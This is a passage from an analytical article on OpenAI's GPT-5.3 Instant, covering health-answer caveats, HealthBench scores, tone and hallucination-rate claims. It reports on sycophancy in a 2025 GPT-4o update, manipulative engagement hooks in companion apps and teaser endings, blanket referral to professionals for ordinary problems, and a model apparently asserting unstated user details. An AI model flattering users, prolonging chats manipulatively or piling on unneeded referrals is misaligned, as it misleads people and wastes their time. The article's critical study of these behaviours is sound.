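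Calibration also varies by task. You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, asked models for numerical probabilities on two kinds of medical decision. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a calibration error of 6.9 points when judging whether a conversation called for emergency care, but 24.1 points when choosing the next step for a patient with an incomplete history.

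### How well a model's words match what it knows

Confidence is harder to calibrate in words than in numbers. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three older models multiple-choice questions and prompted them to express certainty or doubt in each answer. When GPT-4o expressed near-total certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% across five languages. Two Llama 3.1 models from Meta did far worse, at 39% and 49%. Their accuracy was about the same whether they sounded sure or doubtful, so their hedges did not help readers judge which answers were right.

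A model might still use "perhaps" in its own consistent way, which a user could learn. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly, treated agreement among the answers as its internal confidence, and calculated the average confidence behind each hedging word. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's averages were off by 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and by 0.26 on a different kind of task. So a user who had learned what "perhaps" meant on one kind of task would often misread it on another.

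Most models ranked their expressions in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the average rank correlation between tasks for one large Qwen model fell from 0.88 to 0.27. This suggests that models separate hedged from unhedged claims much better than they separate "perhaps" from "probably".

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities to words like "unlikely" than people do. If models also use the words this way when they write, readers will tend to take "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than it does in the model's answer.

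Going by these results, calibration is harder to improve than the toy example suggests. None of these studies included GPT-5.3 Instant, so they don't show whether its calibration improved.

### The argument for cutting caveats

The usual argument for models leaving out caveats is that they take up attention, readers skip them anyway, and they hide the answer. Each premise is partly true.

A needless caveat takes little time from each reader but a lot in total. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If each of them spent three seconds on one needless sentence, the total would be about 190,000 hours a week. But if a sentence of the same length kept one reader in 100,000 out of the hospital, it would prevent 2,300 hospital stays a week, and most of us would consider that worth the time.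 Saving readers' time is a good reason to remove caveats that prevent no harm, but not to remove caveats in general.

The claim that readers skip caveats is most plausible for caveats that appear everywhere. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna recommended seeing a professional in 100% (rounded) of its answers to patients and caregivers. The researchers had included everyday stress and ordinary grief three weeks after a spouse's death as controls. A referral that comes with every answer can't help a reader tell an urgent problem from a minor one.

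But people do notice hedges. Rathi and colleagues showed participants the opening words of an AI's answer to a hard geography question and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants were less likely to rely on answers with hedged openings. The researchers also note that people rely on plain statements more than on emphatically confident ones. This is a serious problem for the argument, because deleting a hedge leaves a plain statement, the wording people rely on most. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research showing that a confident tone raises trust even when the answer is wrong. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved users' trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

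Standing warnings like "AI can make mistakes" have a weaker record. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with a series of cards explaining particular risks, in a preregistered experiment with 500 people. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and cards about health lowered it further. But overall, participants did not become more confident about when to rely on AI. Those who knew more about AI gained confidence from the cards, while those who least enjoyed analytical thinking lost some. A sentence inside an answer probably wouldn't work as well as the cards, since participants had to wait five seconds and then respond to each one.

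More detail about uncertainty can backfire. In an experiment described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at catching its errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations within the answer made them less likely to follow links or search the web. They seem to have treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

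The complaint that caveats hide the answer is about where they are placed. GPT-5.2 Instant put its list of restrictions before the archery formulas, and moving the list to the end would have fixed that part of the problem. But some caveats belong at the top, such as a referral in an emergency, where it is the answer the user needs. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test question about a hemophilia patient who keeps bleeding while his blood pressure drops. The scoring gives the most points for telling the user in the first sentence or two to call for help.

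Caution can also lead models to leave out information, which cutting caveats would not fix. When asked in an open-ended way what they would recommend for binge-eating disorder, the models in the Flathers audit named lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for the condition, in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* recommends making disclaimers compulsory in all medical answers and adapting them to the severity of the case and the kind of question. The recommendation has some merit, because Zhou and colleagues found that people who understood language models less trusted them more, and "I am not a doctor" might change what such a reader believes. But people would soon start skipping a compulsory sentence, so the call to adapt the message to the case is more convincing.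 Overall, the argument for cutting caveats holds for stock disclaimers and blanket referrals, but not for a hedge on a doubtful fact or a condition that changes the advice.

### The HealthBench results

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, is the closest thing to a published test of GPT-5.3 Instant's caveats. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A grading model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the answer's total points divided by the maximum possible. In the hemophilia example, the answer earned 7 points for mentioning fluids and lost 10 for failing to send the user for emergency help, for a total of −3 out of a possible 25.

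HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that models find especially difficult. HealthBench Consensus covers 3,671 conversations and uses only criteria that physicians agreed on. OpenAI reported these results in the system card:

| Measure | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 55.4% | 54.1% | −1.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 26.8% | 25.9% | −0.9 points |
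| HealthBench Consensus | 95.8% | 95.3% | −0.5 points |
| Average length of answer | 2,101 characters | 2,140 characters | +1.9% |

OpenAI summarized the results as "slightly worse performance at essentially matched length". It gave no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise. The matched length is surprising for a model with fewer caveats. At least on health questions, GPT-5.3 Instant replaced whatever it left out with other text.

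Within Consensus, OpenAI named two gains and two losses of more than 2 points. One gain was in hedging under irreducible uncertainty, which rose by 4.0 points. Uncertainty is irreducible when asking the user more questions could not resolve it. *ClinAlign* (2026), which uses a similar classification, gives the example of problems that need a physical examination or a lab test. No chatbot can determine from a description whether a lump is harmless, and a good answer makes that clear.

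Context-seeking rose by 4.4 points. In these cases, the user has left out important information they could supply, such as a child's weight in a question about a dose, and the model should ask for it.

The largest change was a 10.1-point drop in seeking context before referral. HealthBench sorts its conversations about emergency referral into emergencies, non-emergencies and cases that could be either, depending on a missing fact. For example, a headache is usually harmless, but a sudden and extremely severe one can mean bleeding in the brain. According to You et al., a good answer to an uncertain case explains when to seek emergency care, and either asks for the missing fact or goes through the likely possibilities. They counted 180 uncertain cases among the 453 conversations about emergency referral.

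Accuracy also fell by 5.5 points when local healthcare context mattered but was unclear. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the test, shows what such context can include: insurance coverage, drug names and approvals, vaccination schedules, units of measurement and emergency numbers (119 in Japan). A model that answers as if every user were in the United States will get some of these wrong for users elsewhere.

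The model hedged better where doubt was warranted, which is the best evidence that OpenAI did not simply strip out caveats. There is no evidence that the model hedged less where doubt was unwarranted. HealthBench could provide some, because it labels certain conversations as involving no uncertainty, but OpenAI did not report whether the model's hedging changed in those.

The two results on asking questions are harder to reconcile. GPT-5.3 Instant got better at asking for missing information in general but worse at asking when the answer might decide whether someone needs emergency care. Training a model to answer directly could have this effect, but OpenAI offered no explanation. The score also doesn't show whether the model sent too many people to the emergency room or too few. In the tests by You and colleagues, later OpenAI models mostly erred toward sending too many. GPT-5.6 Luna, for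 example, recognized 97% of the clear emergencies but also chose immediate emergency care in 63 of the 180 uncertain cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion 30.0% of the time for context-seeking, 25.8% for emergency referrals and 19.2% for hedging, so the hedging result is somewhat more reliable. But OpenAI compared both models on the same test, and disagreement among doctors would not obviously favor the older one, so the 10.1-point gap deserves to be taken seriously.

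### How OpenAI described the largest fall

In the launch-day PDF of the system card, OpenAI describes the 10.1-point fall as "poorer emergency-triage behavior, especially around when to seek context before referral". The web edition, dated one day earlier, gives the same figure but describes the fall without the words "emergency-triage", as "poorer behavior in seeking context before referral". The PDF also refers to cases where local context "matters but remains unclear", while the web edition refers to cases where it "may be pertinent but is not obvious". OpenAI does not explain the differences in either version.

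The web edition's wording about referrals is more precise in one respect. The PDF's phrase "poorer emergency-triage behavior" could suggest that the model fails to recognize heart attacks, which the figure doesn't show. But the web edition leaves out the word "emergency", so its readers can't tell that these referrals are to emergency care and could think the model just recommends specialists clumsily. On both points the weakness sounds milder in the web edition than in the PDF. OpenAI could have made the narrower claim there and still used the word "emergency".

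### The scores two months later

In the May 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI recalculated the older models' scores with an updated version of the test and began adjusting for length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On the main test, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains the same amount for every 500 below. GPT-5.3 Instant's answers now averaged 1,724 characters, so its raw score of 47.9 rose by 276 / 500 × 2.99 ≈ 1.7 points, to 49.6. The table gives adjusted scores, with raw scores in parentheses.

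| Test | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.6 (51.5) | 49.6 (47.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 23.3 (23.5) | 20.2 (17.8) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.9 (94.9) | 94.6 (94.5) |
| HealthBench Professional | 35.7 (38.3) | 32.9 (33.8) |

The March card did not include HealthBench Professional, which tests answers for clinicians. GPT-5.3 Instant trails its predecessor on all four tests even after the adjustment, and the gap on HealthBench Hard has grown from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

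The drop in the length of GPT-5.3 Instant's health answers, from 2,140 characters to 1,724 by May, probably reflects changes to the model after launch. OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, and the new version of the test is unlikely to be the cause because GPT-5.2 Instant's answers stayed about as long as before. The adjusted scores suggest that the shorter answers left out some useful material as well as padding.

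## Tone: reassurance, assumed feelings and teaser endings

Most complaints about the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant concerned what it wrote about the user. In the launch post, OpenAI conceded that this tone could feel "cringe", meaning that it was "overbearing" or made "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", and gave the example "Stop. Take a breath." Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* adds the example "stop spiraling" and describes Reddit users who felt "infantilized" when they had only wanted information.

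Such phrases are a problem because the model guesses at a feeling or motive the user hasn't expressed, then offers comfort the user didn't ask for. "You're not broken" does both, because it makes sense only as a reply to someone who fears they are broken.

### Warmth, sycophancy and support

Users were not asking for a colder model, and a model can be warm without assuming that they are upset. Eight days after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI began making it warmer. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes chief executive Sam Altman's view that the "real solution" was to let people customize ChatGPT's style. In the OpenAI forum thread *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, one user praised that model's emotional support and its "warm, consistent tone over long conversations".

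Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as "overly flattering or agreeable" behavior. A model can show too much concern for its users and still be quite disagreeable, so two reactions to GPT-5.2 that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* could both be right. The policy researcher Miles Brundage provisionally put GPT-5.2 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the least sycophantic of the models he ranked. Another user likened it to a mix of "a bad-faith cop and overzealous therapist".

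Support for people in distress is harder to separate from cringe, because the words may be identical. "Take a breath" is decent advice for someone who has just written that they are having a panic attack. Too little concern can also do harm. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model, on messages that showed signs of suicide risk. Only 14% of the model's replies invited the user to keep talking, and such invitations became less frequent as conversations went on. The researchers warn that this withdrawal could stigmatize people who turn to a chatbot to work through their feelings. Training a model to avoid every soothing phrase would push it toward the same failure.

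### How the tone changed before March 2026

OpenAI had already withdrawn a model over its tone. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

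The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, since users sometimes favor the more agreeable answer. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Afterwards the company promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

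This history is a reason for caution about GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI recommends as reflecting user feedback. Users can reliably identify an irritating phrase and still rate flattery highly.

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to detect signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately. The model was supposed to de-escalate conversations and point people to crisis services when appropriate, in language that "feels supportive and grounding". On October 27, OpenAI extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. It also added a section on users' ties to the real world, discouraging language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Fortune (2025) reported that the company again stressed its progress on self-harm when it launched GPT-5.2 in December.

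These changes may well explain the therapeutic tone, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. Acute distress is rare in everyday questions, so a model that tries to detect it will raise many false alarms. In an invented example, one conversation in 1,000 involves real distress, and the model recognizes 90% of these but mistakenly detects distress in 2% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would comfort 900 people who need it and 19,980 who don't, so about 96% of those comforted wouldn't need it. A more cautious detector would annoy fewer users but miss more people in distress.

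According to The Decoder, many users were already complaining of a patronizing attitude toward paying customers when OpenAI took questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1, which was released in November.

OpenAI then adjusted GPT-5.2 Instant twice before replacing it. On January 22, 2026, it changed the default personality through the system prompt to make the model "more conversational" and better at matching its tone to the context. On February 10, it released another update to make responses "more measured and grounded in tone" and to put the most important information first more reliably. The stated aims differ somewhat, which suggests that OpenAI was still looking for the right default. The updates also complicate any comparison with GPT-5.3 Instant, because the launch post doesn't identify which version of GPT-5.2 Instant wrote its examples.

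### Burnt toast and breathing exercises

In the OpenAI forum thread *5.2 regressed behavior, bad memory, hallucinates*, a paying user complained that GPT-5.2 suggested a "grounding exercise" when the user mentioned being frustrated and asked what to cook. It kept returning to breathing exercises even after giving cooking instructions. "I am NOT PANICKING," the user wrote. In the same thread, a developer of custom chatbots passed on a customer's complaint about "out of context therapeutic language".

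Several users in Mowshowitz's collection instead found GPT-5.2 cold, boring or "very corporate", and one called the Instant model "colorless". A model could be cold in ordinary conversation and still offer too much comfort at the first hint of trouble. Most of the posters don't say whether they used Instant or Thinking, and satisfied users have little reason to join a thread of complaints. So although the posts illustrate the problem well, they are poor evidence of how common it was. OpenAI's published scores on emotional reliance and self-harm don't help, since they don't measure unneeded comfort.

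After the launch, Eric Hal Schwartz ran a small comparison for TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of ‘cringe’*, giving GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant the same prompts, chosen to bring out false enthusiasm or awkward empathy. When he wrote "I just burned my toast," GPT-5.2 told him that one burnt slice "does not define your life or your abilities". GPT-5.3 Instant wrote that "burning toast happens to everyone" and then gave the same advice. When he had forgotten his reusable grocery bags, GPT-5.2 began with "You're not a terrible person." GPT-5.3 Instant wrote that "it's easy to feel a little guilty", which is milder but still a guess about his feelings.

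Schwartz concluded that the new model reduced the cringe but didn't eliminate it. He was looking for it, and five prompts are too few to show how often it occurs. But someone other than OpenAI chose the prompts, and he found a change in the direction OpenAI claimed.

### The San Francisco dating example

OpenAI illustrated the new tone with the prompt "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant's answer opens with "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." OpenAI says GPT-5.3 Instant "jumps straight into the answer" without that statement. The new answer does omit it, but also begins by reassuring the user and does so again several times.

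| | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "you're not broken, and it's not just you" | Many people struggle, "not usually because there's something wrong with them" |
| Later reassurance | "None of those mean you're unlovable." | "You might not be the problem"; "Not a personal failure." |
| Implied compliment | Attractive, socially skilled people struggle too | Dating there is "harder for high-quality people" |
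| Possible causes in the user's own dating life | Too narrow a social circle, the wrong places to meet people, a pattern of unavailable partners | None |
| Personal details stated as fact | None | The user wants authenticity and depth, and is moving to New York soon |
| Numbered points | 6 | 9 |

The new opening reduces the fault OpenAI named, because it refers to people in general and so doesn't presume that this user feels broken.

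The rest of the answer is less convincing. The user asked why they can't find love, and the older model at least suggested some causes they could do something about. GPT-5.3 Instant blames city culture, timing, the pool of people and chance, then rules out a personal failure, though the prompt doesn't contain enough information to rule that out. It also tells an unhappily single user that San Francisco is especially frustrating for thoughtful and emotionally deep people, which is closer to sycophancy than anything in the older answer.

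The new model also makes strange claims about the user. It writes "Based on how you talk about relationships", although the eight-word prompt describes no relationship, and adds, "You're actually moving to New York soon". ChatGPT can draw on memories from earlier conversations, so OpenAI may have run the prompt on the account of someone who was moving. If so, the comparison is fair only if GPT-5.2 Instant had the same memories. Its answer shows no sign of them, and it asks for the user's age range and what kind of relationship they want.

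The model may instead have made the details up, in which case OpenAI's example of reduced assumptions contains many unwarranted ones. Memory seems more likely, because a planned move is an odd thing to invent, although the model had just named New York as a place where former San Franciscans find love. OpenAI doesn't comment on the passage. The two answers therefore show that GPT-5.3 Instant can begin a reply without telling the user how they feel, but not that it reassures less overall or makes fewer assumptions. The new answer is also longer, which doesn't fit well with OpenAI's description of the style as "more to-the-point".

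### Endings that invite another question

Both dating answers and both answers to the launch post's baseball question end with a passage that begins "If you want". In its baseball answer, GPT-5.3 Instant offers to explain why the offseason felt quieter than expected, "which is actually an interesting signal about MLB's next phase". Its archery answer also uses "If you want" near the end, so the poem is the only one of its four launch answers without the phrase. The habit predates GPT-5.3 Instant, and OpenAI evidently saw no problem with displaying it.

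MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a Reddit discussion from March 7 in which people shared examples of teaser endings. In one, ChatGPT answered a question about the wolf cut, a shaggy hairstyle, and ended by hinting at "one very specific mistake" by stylists that could "completely ruin it", without naming the mistake. On March 16, thirteen days after the launch, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to improve its "follow-up tone" and reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". OpenAI did not publish how often these endings appeared before or after the update.

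An "If you want" offer to convert a recipe to metric units isn't a teaser, because the user knows exactly what they would get. The wolf-cut ending only hints at a mistake and leaves out what it is. The answer should have described the mistake if it could ruin the haircut, and otherwise the hint was misleading.

Explicit offers can be useful, because people often don't know what to ask next. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, the writer had asked about heart valve replacement. After a full explanation, ChatGPT offered to cover what the operation feels like, how risky it is, what the survival rates are, and which famous people have had it ("there are quite a few"). A patient would probably want to know about the risks, but the writer asked about the celebrities and lost half an hour to the topic.

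Research on questions at the start of an exchange also gives some support to both sides. In the experiment in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered a model's clarifying questions before it responded were more satisfied and felt that the response better matched what they wanted. But they also spent less time reviewing responses and more often accepted them unchanged, including ones with errors. Closing offers may work differently, but the experiment suggests that satisfaction alone is not enough to judge a conversational habit.

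The strongest data on prolonging conversations comes from companion apps, which offer simulated friends and partners. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes a working paper co-authored by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. The apps used at least one manipulative tactic in more than 37% of conversations in which users said they were leaving. These tactics kept users longer, sometimes increasing engagement after the goodbye as much as 14-fold. An offer to explain baseball economics applies far less pressure, so the 14-fold figure can't be applied to ChatGPT. The findings do confirm that the last lines of a reply can keep people in a chat they meant to end.

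Some users of general chatbots also feel this pull. One participant interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) said that "every chat ends with a series of questions" and compared this to social media. Another had told the chatbot to stop asking questions but found that "it still has the last word".

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of harmful social behavior in chatbots, sets a stricter standard. It defines an engagement hook as anything a model does to prolong a chat, bring the user back later or make them emotionally dependent, when it goes "beyond what users actually asked for". The wolf-cut teaser clearly qualifies, but a strict reader could also count a harmless offer of further help. The test also covers eight other faults, such as flattery and claims to have emotions. Among OpenAI's later models, the overall violation rate fell from 27.2% of checks for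 GPT-5.5 to 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Huang and colleagues point out that a violation marks behavior that earlier research links to risk, and doesn't prove that a user was harmed.

The TechRadar writer was convinced that the teaser endings were meant to prolong conversations. But in August 2025, when ChatGPT began reminding users to take breaks, OpenAI said it measured success by return visits, not session length (9to5Mac, 2025). That would weaken its motive to prolong a single chat, though not its motive to bring users back. The endings could also have arisen without any such aim, if users gave higher ratings to answers that closed with an attentive offer. No public evidence settles whether OpenAI wanted longer conversations. It was right to cut the teasers either way, but it may also have removed some useful offers by putting "If you want…" on the same list.

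### Personalization and other languages

Users who dislike the default tone can choose another base style in ChatGPT's Personalization menu and adjust traits such as warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use. OpenAI promised more control of this kind after the GPT-4o withdrawal, reasoning that a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. These settings work well for differences in taste but less well for cringe, since less warm replies can still be wrong about how someone feels. Users also can't override the Model Spec's root rules, which include its section on real-world ties, so asking for more warmth doesn't permit the model to encourage emotional reliance.

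Offers at the end of responses proved harder to switch off. The TechRadar writer with the heart valve question found a slider for follow-up suggestions in the mobile app but not on the website. There he added a custom instruction against suggesting related topics, which reduced the offers but didn't eliminate them. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, neither a settings toggle nor the instruction "Do not ask follow-up questions" worked, but "You should never end a response by asking a question" did. However, a model that follows this instruction may also fail to ask for information it needs.

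OpenAI listed tone among the model's remaining limitations and promised to keep monitoring feedback. It said ChatGPT's style in some languages, "such as Japanese and Korean", could sound "stilted or overly literal". Both languages mark politeness in their verb endings, so a model must choose how formal to be in almost every sentence, a choice it can often avoid in English. All four launch examples are in English, and OpenAI offered no evidence that the improvement in tone extended to other languages.

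## Factual accuracy and answers drawn from the web

In its launch post, OpenAI gave percentages only for the improvement in accuracy. All of them are reductions in the hallucination rate, the share of a model's answers or claims that are factually wrong or made up. Tests count hallucinations in quite different ways, so a rate means little without its definition.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, defines a hallucination broadly, as any statement that is incorrect, invented or unjustified. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, uses a narrower definition. Its graders record a wrong answer as an error rather than a hallucination if the model expresses doubt about it. For example, if a model gets the year of a treaty wrong, "It dates from 1871" would be a hallucination, but "I'm not sure, possibly 1871" would be an error. A model that stops hedging could therefore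 get a worse score without making more mistakes.

Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes the AA-Omniscience Index, which adds points for correct answers and deducts them for hallucinations, but has no penalty for declining to answer. A model can therefore raise its score by declining questions it would otherwise get wrong, even if it answers no more of them correctly than before.

OpenAI didn't say whether it counted errors by claim or by answer for GPT-5.3 Instant. An answer that makes 20 claims and gets one wrong has an error rate of 5% by claim, but counts as one wrong answer if errors are counted by answer. OpenAI was clearer in May, when it said the next model, GPT-5.5 Instant, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, as Peters reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*.

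### OpenAI's two tests

OpenAI ran two internal tests. One covered higher-stakes fields "such as medicine, law, and finance", and the other used anonymized ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI reported results for each test with and without web access. The last two columns below show what each reduction would mean for invented starting rates of 2% and 10%.

| Test | Web access | Reported reduction | New rate if the old one was 2% | New rate if the old one was 10% |
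|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-stakes fields | Yes | 26.8% | 1.46% | 7.32% |
| Higher-stakes fields | No | 19.7% | 1.61% | 8.03% |
| User-flagged conversations | Yes | 22.5% | 1.55% | 7.75% |
| User-flagged conversations | No | 9.6% | 1.81% | 9.04% |

These are relative reductions, so their effect depends on the original error rate. If 10% of answers were bad, a 26.8% cut would lower the rate to about 7.3%, or one fewer bad answer in every 37, which a frequent user might notice. If the rate were 2%, the same cut would lower it to about 1.5%, or one fewer bad answer in every 187, which hardly anyone would notice.

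OpenAI didn't publish the old rates, although it had published hallucination rates for earlier models. Around the launch of GPT-5, it charted rates on three tests of factual answers. They ranged from 0.6% to 5.7% for five reasoning models with browsing, and from 0.8% to 37.7% without browsing, in a chart that included two more models. A 26.8% cut would reduce the lowest rate with browsing by about 0.16 percentage points and the highest by about 1.5 points.

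Without the older model's error rates, readers also can't tell whether web access made the improvement larger. Suppose the older model was wrong 5% of the time with the web and 20% without it. The 26.8% reduction with the web would then be 1.3 percentage points, and the 19.7% reduction without it would be 3.9 points, about three times as large.

Reporting error rates alongside a relative decrease takes little space. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the paper on Google's medical model MedGemma, gives both in one sentence. Inaccurate answers decreased by about 17% in relative terms, from 18.5% for the general model to 15.4% for the medical one.

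OpenAI gave no sample sizes or error bars either, and these matter most for the smallest figure, the 9.6% reduction. If each model had answered 1,000 questions and the older one had got 100 wrong, a 9.6% reduction would mean about 90 errors for the new model. The 95% margin of error on that difference is roughly 26 errors, so the result could easily be chance. With a starting error rate of 10%, each model would have to answer about 7,200 questions before a 9.6% reduction exceeded the margin of error. Giving both models the same questions would lower that number somewhat. OpenAI has enough traffic to run a test of that size, but it hasn't said whether it did.

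OpenAI measured the reductions against "prior models" without naming them. VentureBeat described the baseline as "its predecessor", while *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* (Ticong, 2026) kept the plural, "earlier models". If the baseline included GPT-5.1 Instant or the original GPT-5 Instant, some of the improvement may already have arrived with GPT-5.2 Instant in December. VentureBeat also wrote that hallucinations fell "by up to 26.8%", which is fair as long as readers know that the other three results were lower and that one was barely a third as large.

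Neither the launch post nor the system card gives an absolute hallucination rate for GPT-5.3 Instant. A figure found online, such as a claim that the model is wrong some fixed percentage of the time, has no visible source if it comes without a named test or is attributed to OpenAI's launch material.

The medical results from the first test don't necessarily conflict with the new model's slightly lower HealthBench score, because HealthBench measures more than accuracy.

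### Testing on questions that an earlier model got wrong

The user-flagged conversations are useful test material because they contain questions that people actually asked. But each conversation was included because a user reported that an earlier model had made a mistake in it, so the test favors almost any new model.

If an older and a newer model each get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, they are equally accurate on that set. But if 80 of those errors are shared, then on a test built from the older model's 100 errors, the older model would fail all 100 and the newer one would fail 80, which looks like a 20% reduction in errors. A test built from the newer model's errors would make the older one look better by the same amount.

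Chance can add to this advantage. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so some flagged errors would disappear if the same model answered again. If OpenAI compared the new model's answers with the original flagged ones, part of the reduction comes from the second attempt. If it also reran the older models, as would be normal, that effect goes away, but the new model would still benefit from the choice of questions.

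The size of this advantage depends on which model wrote the flagged answers. It is largest if they came from the older model in OpenAI's comparison. If they came from a still older model, neither of the compared models wrote them, and the bias should be small. OpenAI did not say which model wrote them. It said only that the conversations "tend to be especially hallucination-prone", which warns readers that the error rates are unusually high but not that the comparison may be biased.

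OpenAI explains in the system card that it built one safety test around cases its existing models handled poorly, and that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. It is less careful about the flagged conversations, which have a similar origin, but the same caution applies to them.

The 9.6% reduction without web access is small enough that selection could explain all of it. The 22.5% reduction with web access is harder to dismiss, and the gap between them is mild evidence that the new model uses web pages better. The higher-stakes test is probably a better guide to overall accuracy, but OpenAI hasn't said how it chose those questions, so selection could affect that result too.

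Users can also flag only the errors they notice, so a test built from their complaints will tend to miss errors that are harder to spot, which are often more dangerous. For example, people can easily catch a false date in an answer about their own home town, but anyone except a lawyer may miss a plausible but invented court case.

### How a model combines search results with what it knows

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides a chatbot's web search into three stages. The model first decides whether to search. If it does, it rewrites the user's request as one or more short queries, and it may send more queries after seeing the first results. It then writes an answer from the results and what it learned in training.

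At the last stage, the model's input contains the user's question and the text of the search results, while its trained knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. No fixed rule determines how much the model should rely on the search results and how much on its trained knowledge. It could give the boiling point of water without using the web, but it must rely on the web for last night's election result. Most questions about the news need both, because the event is recent but the background that explains it is older.

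Overindexing on search results means giving them too much weight. OpenAI wrote that this "could lead to long lists of links or loosely connected information". For example, if a user asks whether to refinance a mortgage after a cut in interest rates, a model that overindexes might only summarize news stories about the cut. A better answer would take the new rate from the news and use financial knowledge to explain how long the savings would take to cover the fees. Worse, the model might repeat a false claim from a web page even though it had learned the right answer in training.

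A model can also rely too little on the web, by skipping the search or by trusting outdated knowledge over what it finds. Training it to rely less on search results risks causing this problem.

Some outside evidence suggests that GPT-5.3 Instant searched the web less than its predecessor. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT sends to the browser while it answers, including the search queries and the pages they return. GPT-5.3 Instant averaged 1.06 queries and 18.7 candidate pages per answer, compared with 2.36 queries and 39.4 pages for GPT-5.2 Instant. The average number of pages cited hardly changed, falling from 5.9 to 5.6.

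The new model read about half as much as its predecessor but cited about as much, which fits OpenAI's description of a model that depends less on the web. The comparison is rough, because Jiang and colleagues had recorded only 32 questions with GPT-5.2 Instant before OpenAI withdrew it, against 80 with GPT-5.3 Instant. They also didn't measure accuracy. Reading fewer pages may reduce clutter, but it also leaves fewer chances to catch an error in a source.

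The change in queries was larger for questions in Chinese. GPT-5.2 Instant searched in both Chinese and English in 96.8% of those runs, whereas GPT-5.3 Instant searched only in English in 67.0% of them. An English-only search could easily miss the best source for a question about a local regulation in China, for example.

GPT-5.3 Instant also draws on different web pages when it is asked the same question again. Jiang and colleagues asked it each question 20 times. On average, 40.8% of the candidate pages for a question appeared in only one run, and only 9.4% appeared in 14 or more. The single pair of answers OpenAI published therefore shows only one of many possible results.

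### The baseball example

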